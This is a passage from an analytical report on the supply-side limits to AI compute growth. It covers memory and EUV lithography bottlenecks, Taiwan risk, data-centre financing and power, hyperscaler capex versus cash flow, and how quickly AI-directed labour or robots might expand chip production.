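Patel's interviewer suggested that AI agents working alone for hours might not need such speed. Patel replied that developers could already use existing chips to offer perhaps half the speed at a quarter or a fifth of the price, but that customers don't want it. A developer running a very large number of automated researchers might choose differently, since it could run more of them if each worked more slowly. But slower researchers would take longer over any work they had to do in sequence.

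The memory shortage goes back to 2023, when SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were losing money on memory and stopped building fabs. According to Patel, AI specialists could clearly see the growing need for memory about a year before prices rose. The companies took another three to six months to start building, and fabs take two years to build. More than three years separate the first clear signs of demand from the first substantial new supply, which Patel expected in late 2027 or 2028. Better forecasting could have brought that supply forward by more than a year, even with no change in construction speed.

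Until the new fabs open, the companies are producing as much as they can in existing ones, including a fab in Taiwan that Micron bought from a maker of older kinds of chips. In July 2026, ASML said that prices for both HBM and ordinary memory still showed a clear need for more supply. It expected its revenue from memory makers to rise by 75% that year and its revenue from makers of advanced logic to rise by 25%. ASML's customers were planning several very large memory fabs, but these would open in stages over the coming years. In October, the customers were still raising their forecasts of the equipment they would need. Memory will therefore probably remain scarce through most of 2027.

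High prices don't automatically lead to more HBM. Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, because its price had risen sharply while companies had agreed HBM prices in advance. AI chip designers would probably have to offer more in the next round of contracts, for 2027, to persuade memory makers to switch more wafers to HBM.

### What phones and PCs could release

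Higher memory prices make phones and PCs more expensive, so people buy fewer of them, which frees memory for AI. Patel estimated that the cost of the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to about $150. Cheap phones are affected more because memory makes up a larger part of their cost.

Chiam and colleagues calculated how much memory would become available if consumer shipments fell. In their middle case, a 25% drop would release about 7% of all DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the demand for HBM in 2026. But the same wafers would produce only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, so HBM supply would grow by much less. The last column of the table includes this correction.

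| Fall in consumer shipments | Share of all DRAM released | Bits released, relative to HBM demand | HBM the same wafers could make, relative to HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 32% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 7% | 80% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 14% | 160% | 40–53% |

AI servers also use ordinary DRAM, so some of the memory would not need conversion. Nvidia tripled the amount attached to each general-purpose processor in its Rubin racks, to 1,536 gigabytes. Even so, halving phone and PC sales would free enough memory for at most about one more year of growth at recent rates.

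SemiAnalysis's written forecast was also for a smaller fall. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues assumed that consumer shipments would drop by 10–15% and thought that memory makers had already planned for this. In the interview published around the same time, Patel projected a much steeper decline for smartphones, from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. The percentage of smartphone memory freed would be smaller than the percentage fall in sales, because most of the lost sales would be of cheap models with little memory.

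### Older processes as a substitute

If EUV machines ran short, chipmakers could go back to 7-nanometre processes that print all their patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as Chinese fabs already do. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The much newer B100 performs only a little over three times as many. If speed were the only difference, old fabs could contribute substantially to computing power.

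Patel thinks it would be much larger in practice. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. Patel puts the speed at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack and about a tenth of that between racks. Spreading a model over more chips that are each weaker therefore wastes time on communication. When two leading Chinese models generate text at 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips achieve roughly 20 times the performance of its older Hopper chips, far more than the difference in their arithmetic speed alone would produce.

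But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing technology, so nearly all of that factor of 20 must come from better chip design, networking and software. Designers could apply some of these improvements to 7-nanometre chips, as Patel acknowledges, and more research labour might help them do so. Huawei already joins two dies in one package to make up for its lack of finer processes. Chips made with older processes would still use more power for the same work, and developers would turn to them mainly if compute became so valuable that the extra cost no longer mattered.

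Chipmakers would still depend on ASML if they used older processes. The company planned to ship about 130 of the most advanced kind of DUV machine in 2026, as many as in 2025, and to increase capacity by 30% in 2027, the same increase it planned for EUV. China may add to the supply. Patel expects that by 2030 it will be making its own DUV machines, perhaps 100 a year, and will have working EUV machines that it can't yet produce in volume.

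### Taiwan and other single points of failure

A fire at a Zeiss mirror plant or a long stoppage at ASML would hold back every maker of advanced chips. Existing EUV machines could keep running for a while, but fabs waiting for new ones would open late. Spreading chip production across more companies would not remove this risk, because Samsung and Intel buy their EUV machines from ASML too.

Losing Taiwan's fabs would be worse. Patel estimates that it would cut new AI capacity at the end of the decade from hundreds of gigawatts a year to 10 or 20, all from Intel and Samsung. This is a rough guess, but a cut of at least nine tenths is plausible given TSMC's share of advanced production. AI chips already in data centres would keep working, but if supply fell by nine tenths from its present path, the installed stock would grow by about 15% over the following year instead of 150%.

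Evacuating TSMC's engineers would save much of their knowledge, but they would need years to rebuild the fabs elsewhere. Lithography machines also contain chips made in Taiwan, so rebuilding would depend partly on the chip production that had been lost. TSMC's expansion abroad reduces the risk only slowly, since about two thirds of its new fabs are in Taiwan.

### How suppliers respond to demand

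Chip suppliers have lived through many booms that ended in a glut, so they tend to build less than their customers ask for. These cuts compound along the supply chain. If five companies in a row each plan for 10% less than their customer's forecast, the last one builds for 59% of the original forecast (0.9⁵). Their caution is partly justified, but it means a sudden increase in the value of AI compute could take a long time to affect how much a company like Zeiss builds.

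ASML's prices also gave little sign of the shortage. Its machines cost $300 million to $400 million each, and according to Patel, it has never raised prices by more than the machines improved. Patel suggested that an investor could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then resell that right once chipmakers realised they were short of machines, but doubted that ASML would agree. In July 2026, however, Dassen told analysts that current conditions gave ASML more flexibility on pricing.

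Orders have had a clearer effect. Chipmakers' customers are signing long-term agreements, which gives chipmakers the confidence to order machines further ahead. In March, Patel expected ASML to make only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. By July, ASML was considering that level for 2028, and by October it wanted more. Its target for 2026 had risen by only about five machines since April. Demand can therefore change ASML's output substantially within two years, but hardly at all within a few months.

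The increases that ASML announced in July needed no new cleanroom space, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Larger increases may require new buildings, and the company began building a second major campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers have asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. If they commit early enough, ASML and Zeiss can start training specialists and expanding their suppliers' capacity before the machines become the main constraint.

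## Paying for and powering data centres

Finished chips add to the world's compute only once someone has paid for them, put them in a building and connected them to electricity. Funding and power both became harder to get in 2026. But companies can expand them faster than they can expand chip production, so shortages of either are more likely to delay growth than to limit it for many years.

### What a gigawatt costs

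Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity, not counting power for cooling and electrical losses, costs about $50 billion. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same figure as an upper estimate. S&P Global (2026) gives a lower range of $25 billion to $30 billion, but for a data centre that only runs models, at September 2025 costs.

Loans for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, give a rough breakdown of costs. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for the company. The developers of five data centres for Anthropic's chips borrowed another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, with sites ranging from $8 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. Patel puts the cost of power plants at $1,500 per kilowatt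 for efficient gas and up to $3,500 for alternatives. A site needs 20–30% more power than its servers draw.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt of servers |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | about $35 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $8–13 billion |
| On-site power plant | $2–4 billion |
| Total | $45–52 billion |

The true total could be higher, because owners usually add their own money to what they borrow. Chips and the equipment around them make up two thirds to three quarters of the cost. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a similar split in Alphabet's spending in the third quarter of 2026, with about 65% going to servers and networking and 35% to data centres. Power plants account for less than a tenth of the cost, so a developer can pay double for electricity equipment without changing the total much.

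### Why so little of the money reaches ASML

The EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion. If they last ten years, they add $120 million to the cost of each gigawatt, or 0.2% of the total. If ASML doubled its prices, buyers would therefore pay only about 0.2% more for AI compute.

The suppliers with the scarcest capacity don't sell to the highest bidder. TSMC and ASML have kept their prices moderate, so most of the profit from scarcity has gone to memory makers and to Nvidia, whose margins Patel puts at over 70%. Patel also says TSMC would rather make Amazon's ordinary processors than Amazon's AI chips, because it expects demand for ordinary processors to be more stable.

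Nvidia secured its supply by placing large orders early. Google asked TSMC for more after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, but TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. By then, even a very high bid could only have taken wafers from other customers.

### Capital intensity and Rock's law

Capital intensity is the amount a business invests for each dollar of revenue. Chipmaking has needed heavy investment for decades, because each new process takes more steps and more expensive machines. Rock's law, named after the venture capitalist Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years.

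In recent decades, fab costs have risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts. A leading fab cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s. TSMC's additional $100 billion for Arizona should pay for four or more plants, or up to $25 billion each. That is a 25-fold rise in thirty years, with costs doubling every six or seven years. Rock's law would have put the price at about $180 billion. The cost of a whole fab also overstates how much more expensive production has become, since newer fabs are larger and put far more transistors on each wafer.

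TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. That is less than a tenth of what the hyperscalers, its largest indirect customers, are spending. The hyperscalers could pay for eight Arizona plants with three months of capital spending. So a lack of money in the industry as a whole isn't holding back fab construction. Chipmakers worry more about who would pay for the plants if demand fell.

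The AI cloud business has become extremely capital-intensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division invested $51.1 billion, more than its $46.0 billion of revenue. Oracle invested $28.5 billion in its quarter to August, on revenue of $19.3 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The companies can invest more than their revenue only because they are building for revenue they expect in later years.

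### Spending in late 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, with hyperscaler capex growing by about 70% a year. The latest company reports show even faster growth. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Including Oracle, the annual rate is about $950 billion.

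Some of this money is not for AI. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But the five companies' total leaves out specialised AI clouds, xAI and all of China. A worldwide rate of around $1 trillion a year therefore seems about right for late 2026.

The growth in spending also fits the measured growth in compute sold. If spending rises by 84% and a dollar buys 32% more compute, buyers get 2.4 times as much compute as the year before, close to the 2.5-fold increase in sales.

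Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027. 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. The four companies' guidance for 2026 is $720 billion to $740 billion. Spending $1 trillion would be a 37% increase, enough for about 1.8 times as much compute, and $1.3 trillion would be a 78% increase, enough for about 2.3 times as much. Analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. Their consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

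### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for this spending from their own businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that their capex was growing by 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, was growing by 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, the difference between the two, would turn negative.

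The table compares Epoch AI's projection for each company with what happened. The quarterly figures come from 第一财经 and, for Oracle, from 24/7 Wall St.

| Company | When capex would exceed operating cash flow (June projection) | Free cash flow in latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | Around June 2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
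| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | Third quarter of 2026 | −$31.5 billion |

The projection for the group was right, although the companies define free cash flow slightly differently. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trends implied. A $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of TPU stock for sale to customers contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. Microsoft looks better partly because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, which reduced its spending. A single quarter can also be misleading. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies other than Oracle still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier.

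A company's capital spending can quickly outgrow the cash its operations bring in. Amazon's operating cash flow over twelve months rose by 29%, or about $38 billion, to $168.3 billion, while its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion (Amazon, 2026). Those purchases therefore grew by about $2.50 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

These companies can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because they pay for a server when they buy it but count the cost against profit over several years. But they now depend more on outside investors. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its shares fell almost 13% the day after it published its results, the worst trading day in its history (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings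 are a crucial report card*). Weak growth in its search business was part of the reason, so the fall was not only a reaction to AI spending.

### What fourfold growth would cost

The leading AI developers have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so they could sustain this growth by taking a larger share.

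That can't continue for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years, or in three if the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as sales recently have. After that, their compute can quadruple each year only if the world's does too.

Epoch AI concludes that capex would then have to more than double every year. Its own figures imply something closer to tripling. If the amount of compute sold grows by a factor of *g* a year and each dollar buys 1.32 times as much as the year before, spending has to grow by a factor of

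*g* / 1.32.

The table starts from Epoch AI's assumption of $1 trillion of capital spending on AI in 2027 and compares the result with a world economy of about $120 trillion, roughly its present size.

| Annual growth in compute sold | Annual growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.9 times | $7 trillion | 6% |
| 3 times | 2.3 times | $12 trillion | 10% |
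| 4 times | 3.0 times | $28 trillion | 23% |

Even the slowest of these paths would require an investment boom with few precedents. Faster improvement in price-performance would reduce the spending needed. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, quadrupling computing power every year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold a year, reaching about $19 trillion in 2030. Automated chip research could speed up this improvement, but price-performance would have to triple every year to slow spending growth to about a third a year.

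### Whether AI could pay for its own growth

AI revenue is growing fast enough to make some of this expansion plausible. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, to over $47 billion. Cloud revenue in the third quarter was up 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google.

Old chips have kept their value too. In its quarter to August, Oracle renewed or resold expiring chip contracts at 20% above their original prices, although most of the chips were at least four years old, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙玥's (2026) account of the company's investor call. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and has seen AI developers pay up to $2.40. These prices reassure lenders, who might otherwise fear that new chips will quickly make old ones worthless. But the prices also reflect a shortage, and rents could fall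 sharply if supply grew fourfold a year.

If investment triples every year, AI can fund the whole expansion from revenue only if each dollar invested earns about $2 a year, because all earlier investment adds up to only half of the current year's. Patel estimates that early in 2026 Anthropic earned $20 billion a year using equipment that had cost about $50 billion, or 40 cents a year per dollar invested. At that rate, revenue from the older equipment would pay for a fifth of the current year's investment, even with no running costs.

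That is conceivable if AI can replace highly paid workers. Patel's interviewer imagined an H100 that did the work of a professional worth over $100,000 a year. If such a chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server, building and power, it would earn the required $2 per dollar. This would be harder at scale. If the total of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 quadrupled every year, it would reach 1.3 billion by the end of 2028. At $100,000 each, they would have to earn about as much as the entire world economy produces today. Either the price of their work would fall far below $100,000, or output would have to grow enormously. Epoch AI likewise thinks fourfold growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

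For the next few years, outside investors can cover much of the gap. Lenders committed much of the nearly $50 billion for Anthropic before its revenue surged. A separate company borrows the money, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Its lease payments go towards the debt, and lenders can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, guarantees most of the loan.

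The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. The largest guaranteed part of the debt pays 5.75% interest, while a $4.5 billion part that has no guarantee and is repaid last pays 8.5%. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way by 2028. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that would be about $700 billion of equipment.

Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, in an article introducing a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies. Both can be right, because a company with a famous customer and a rich guarantor can borrow far more easily than one without. Still, $50 billion is only about 5% of a year's AI capex. Guarantees also become less reassuring as they grow, because a slump in AI demand would hurt Broadcom and its customers at the same time.

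### Whether money can solve the power problem

A large data centre can't connect to the grid until the grid operator has checked whether its lines can carry the load and, often, built new ones. In crowded regions this can take several years. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery commonly takes two years or more. Gas turbines are also scarce. Patel says Google was paying deposits in 2026 for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and Elon Musk found that parts for one type of turbine had delivery dates stretching beyond 2030.

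Patel nevertheless thinks power will not be the main limit, because developers can generate electricity on site. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, and together they could produce perhaps 60 gigawatts of capacity a year. But Patel's firm tracks 16 makers of gas-fuelled generating equipment, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. These alternatives are dirtier or more expensive, but buyers can accept this because electricity is a small part of the total cost of computing. If the price of power doubled, the hourly cost of an H100 would rise from about $1.40 to $1.50. Patel expects on-site generation to supply about half of all new capacity by the end of the decade.

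Much of the existing grid's capacity also sits idle for most of the year, because utilities build enough for the hottest days. Patel estimates that using batteries or backup generators to meet peak demand on those days could free up to 20% of US capacity, about 200 gigawatts, for data centres. He says regulators would first have to approve difficult changes.

This argument is convincing for the next few years. Adding 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, as Patel estimates, would require 24 to 39 gigawatts of electricity, including cooling and losses. The argument is less certain for 200 gigawatts a year, which would require up to 260 gigawatts plus reserves. Generators on order still have to be turned into working power plants, and on-site plants need gas pipelines and pollution permits as well as engines.

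Skilled labour could also run short. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at its peak. Building 200 gigawatts a year in the same way would take over 800,000 workers, roughly the number of electricians in the United States. Developers can reduce the labour needed on site by having factories deliver whole rows of servers with wiring and cooling already in place.

Musk has proposed avoiding the power problem by putting data centres in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. Patel points out that this would save on only a small part of the cost while making repairs much harder. Around 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need to be removed, even if only to be plugged back in. Testing chips on the ground, packing them and launching them might take six months, a tenth of a five-year working life. Orbital data centres would also need the same scarce chips as those on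 the ground.

### Delays at actual sites

Company reports from 2026 show both rapid construction and delays. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in its quarter to August, with more than 300,000 chips. This was almost three times as much as in the previous quarter and 73% of what it delivered in the whole previous year.

Two of its planned sites have had more trouble. A gas pipeline for a data centre in New Mexico was behind schedule, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Oracle plans to use fuel cells there, but in September it was still applying for an air permit. At the other site, in Wisconsin, it was working with regulators on a grid connection. Oracle said construction was going well at both sites and that neither would affect its revenue forecast for the year.

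Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 slightly, from $175 billion to $170 billion (3%), because other companies delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft didn't say how much of the delay came from power, so the delay is evidence of slow data-centre delivery in general.

On this evidence, a lack of power can delay individual sites even when the owner has plenty of money, but companies with many sites can shift much of their growth elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* supports this, finding that the record power capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven. These rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so compute per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% a year.

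### Data centres and fabs compared

Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build and that Amazon has built one in as little as eight months. The largest sites take longer, but Epoch AI finds that even they go from empty land to operation in under two years. A fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output.

Data centres can also open in stages, whereas a fab needs a complete set of tools before it can make any advanced chips. At Abilene, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings by September and was already earning money from them.

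The difference in build times matters most when demand is growing quickly. If the number of AI chips sold keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, a developer who can build in one year has to plan for 1.6 times today's sales, while a chipmaker whose new fab takes three years has to plan for about four times. The chipmaker will also lose far more if the forecast is wrong.

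## How fast production could grow if AI and robots did the work

Much of the delay in making more chips comes from physical work, such as pouring concrete, coating mirrors and connecting tools. If AI could direct the people who do this work, or replace them with robots, production might grow much faster. Davidson and Hadshar call this an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after AI has sped up software research and to go more slowly at first.

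In one proposed scenario, production would grow in stages. AI would first direct human workers, and robots would later take over the physical work. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines could copy themselves within days or weeks, but nobody yet knows how to build them.

### AI directing human workers

Manual workers could wear phones or other sensors that let AI watch what they do and advise them in real time. AI could use the recordings to improve a factory's processes, and could coordinate thousands of people on one project. None of this needs better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and instruction.

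Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good direction might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. And if AI took over office work, enough people might move to manual jobs to double that workforce. Together this gives

2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round down to about 10. It is a one-time gain, because human workers can only get so efficient. Spread over five years, it would amount to growth of 58% a year, about as fast as the number of AI chips has been growing anyway.

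For chips, a factor of ten is probably much too high. Productive firms owe some of their lead to better workers and better equipment, so the gains overlap. A fab's output is limited by its machines, which already run day and night. Construction could speed up more, but not by a factor of three. In VerWey's data, Japan built fabs only 1.3 times as fast as South-East Asia, the slowest region, and 1.6 times as fast as the United States did in the 2010s.

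### How quickly robots could double

Once robots do the physical work, the growth of production depends mainly on how long they take to double the stock of robots and other machines. Today's pace is slow. The number of robots worldwide most recently took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Nearly all of them do narrow, repetitive jobs. As of 2025, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots.

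Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates assume today's physical technology, but unlimited AI to run it. One asks how long American factories would need to produce as much value as the factories themselves are worth. The essay gives manufacturing output as $2.6 billion in 2022 and its physical capital as $5.4 billion, but both should be trillions. Figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put value added, which is output minus purchased inputs, at $2.668 trillion (FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* republishes the series). The stock of fixed assets was $5.464 trillion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The slip affects both numbers equally, so the result stands:

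5.464 / 2.668 = 2.05 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. They give little weight to the fact that complex factories often take more than a year to build, because builders in a hurry can finish even very ambitious ones in less than a year. Human labour also makes up roughly half of the cost of new capital, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. Better management by AI might also cut the time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate about a year or less.

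The unadjusted two years is a reasonable starting point. If each new machine immediately helped to make the next, a payback time of two years would mean a doubling time of 1.4 years. If new capital takes a year to start producing, the formula for growth with a delay gives a doubling time of 2.0 years. With the two and a half years typical of a fab, it gives 2.7 years. Fabs also already run around the clock, so they would gain nothing from switching to continuous operation.

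The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night could do three times as much, and expert direction might double that, so its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes that the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over many years. If robots are to double every *T* years, new factories have to pay for themselves in *T* years too. Suppose a share *c* of the robot's price covers factory capital that would normally last ten years. Then

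240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × (1 − *c* + 10*c*/*T*).

*T* is 1.1 years if *c* is 20%, 1.6 years if it is 50%, and 2.0 years even if it is 100%. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate one to two years, by rougher reasoning. They then halve this because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price, which again gives about a year or less.

They are right to trust this method less than the other. A $100,000 humanoid can't yet do most of what a manual worker does, and its labour would stop being worth $40,000 per worker replaced once hundreds of millions of robots were competing for the same jobs.

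Both estimates assume that robots do nothing except make more robots and factories. Countries now typically reinvest a fifth to a quarter of their output. If robots spent a fifth of their time expanding production, a one-year doubling time would become five years. The essay's main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but an appendix concludes that a few years is likely.

Even a one-year doubling time would not transform chip production at once. The number of chips would grow 2-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, and if performance per chip kept improving 1.6-fold a year, compute sold would grow 3.2-fold instead of 2.5-fold. With a two-year doubling time, the number of chips would grow more slowly than it does now. But some of today's growth comes from taking wafers away from phones, which can't continue for long, whereas robots could keep adding factories.

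### From steady growth to acceleration

Growth would speed up if robots became easier to make. Halving the cost of a robot lets the same workforce build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. Suppose this happens after every *n* doublings of the stock, and the first doubling takes a year. The first *n* doublings then take a year each, the next *n* take six months each, and so on. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take only

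*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*n* years.

| Doublings needed to halve cost (*n*) | Equivalent learning rate | Time to grow 8-fold | Time to grow 32-fold | Time to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.8 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 3 years | 4 years | 5.4 years |
| 5 | 13% | 3 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost never falls | 0% | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |

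No real stock of robots can become infinite, so the model must fail at some point. Before then, the value of *n* matters a lot, but there is little evidence for it. Davidson and Hadshar think it is between 1 and 5, but say they have no trustworthy data for robots. The only robot figure in their table is a 1 from the investment firm ARK Invest, which published no raw data. Estimates of how fast robots are getting cheaper also vary. Goldman Sachs forecast a fall of 15–20% a year, but later found a recent fall of 40%.

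Their economy-wide figure of 3, like their entry for Moore's law, counts doublings of research spending, not output. It happens to match the value of *n* implied by the classic 20% learning rate. But if experience caused only about half of the usual fall in costs, as the wartime cost study suggests, *n* would be about 6.

Lead times also slow the acceleration, because a cheaper factory doesn't necessarily open any sooner. Suppose the stock doubles every year and new capacity takes a year to arrive. For the stock to double every six months, costs would have to fall to a quarter of their starting level, rather than half, according to the formula for growth with a delay. For it to double every three months, costs would then have to fall to an eighth of that lower level. Builders must therefore cut lead times as quickly as costs to achieve acceleration on the scale shown in the table.

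Forethought estimates a roughly 80% chance that chip production alone could sustain accelerating growth, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. It reasons that twice as many robots can build twice as many more, so any improvement in robot design is enough to make growth accelerate. This is plausible as a claim about what happens eventually, but in one of Forethought's own scenarios the process starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speeds up only later.

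### What past surges looked like

American aircraft production in the Second World War is one of the fastest industrial expansions on record. The table uses the Army Air Forces' official statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment*. These begin in 1940, so the 1939 figure is twelve times the January output of 143 military aircraft reported in the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945).

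| Year | Military aircraft | Increase on previous year | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 1,700 | | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 3.5 times | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 times | 318 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 times | 2,615 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 times | 9,524 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 times | 15,173 |

Between 1940 and 1943, aircraft output doubled about every nine months. The number of aircraft understates the growth, because small trainers fell from 45% of the total in 1940 to 8% in 1944, while output of heavy bombers rose 250-fold. Yet growth slowed every year, even though experience was making each aircraft cheaper to build. Part of the reason was that by 1944 the armed forces no longer needed ever more planes.

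Manufacturers did this mostly by hiring more people. The industry grew from fewer than 50,000 wage earners to more than two million, according to the Aerospace Industries Association. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) reported that the number of women making airframes, engines and propellers rose from 23,000 in January 1942 to almost 500,000. This expansion is perhaps the closest precedent for AI-directed labour, because engineers had to divide skilled work into steps that newcomers could learn quickly. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, describes a change from handwork to mass production.

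The industry was already making about 13,000 aircraft a year in 1940, however, more than half of them civilian. Total output rose about 7-fold by 1944, while military output rose 16-fold. Eleven established aircraft companies built 77% of the wartime planes, according to Air Force Magazine's *Who Built the Airplanes?* (2009). Manufacturers still struggled at first with a shortage of machine tools, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020).

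Some products have grown almost as fast in peacetime. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives peak rates of 2-fold a year for mobile phone adoption (1980–1987) and 1.5-fold for solar installation (2001–2010). Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Doubling every one to two years therefore has precedents for single products in high demand.

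No country has expanded all its capital nearly that fast. South Korea's physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, a rate that would double it every five and a half years, according to the essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. China's electricity production grew by 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. A single industry can grow faster by taking workers, materials and machines from other industries, which isn't possible when every industry has to double at once. Chip production is small enough to draw on other industries for labour and concrete, though not for its most specialised machines.

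### Why chips are harder than aircraft

In 1940 the United States still had millions of unemployed people and many underused factories. Chipmakers have little such slack, since TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were already full in 2026. Aircraft makers could also get parts and engines from car companies, but no other industry makes anything close to an EUV machine. A new riveter could be useful within weeks, whereas chipmaking requires precision down to a few nanometres.

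An average across American manufacturing doesn't show these slow links. To double the number of EUV machines in use during 2027, ASML would have to make about 340, four times as many as it plans. If the number of EUV machines grew by a third a year for five years while every other input to chipmaking doubled each year, there would be about four times as many EUV machines and 32 times as much of everything else. Most of that other growth would be useless for making advanced chips unless EUV machines became much faster or chipmakers found a way around them.

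The best reply is that the slow links are slow largely because they depend on rare skills. The essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that complex equipment is expensive mainly because it takes a lot of skilled labour to make only a few units, and gives hospital MRI scanners as an example. EUV machines also fit this description, since their mirrors depend on a small group of specialists at Zeiss. If robots could learn that work, Zeiss could copy the skill to any number of them at once.

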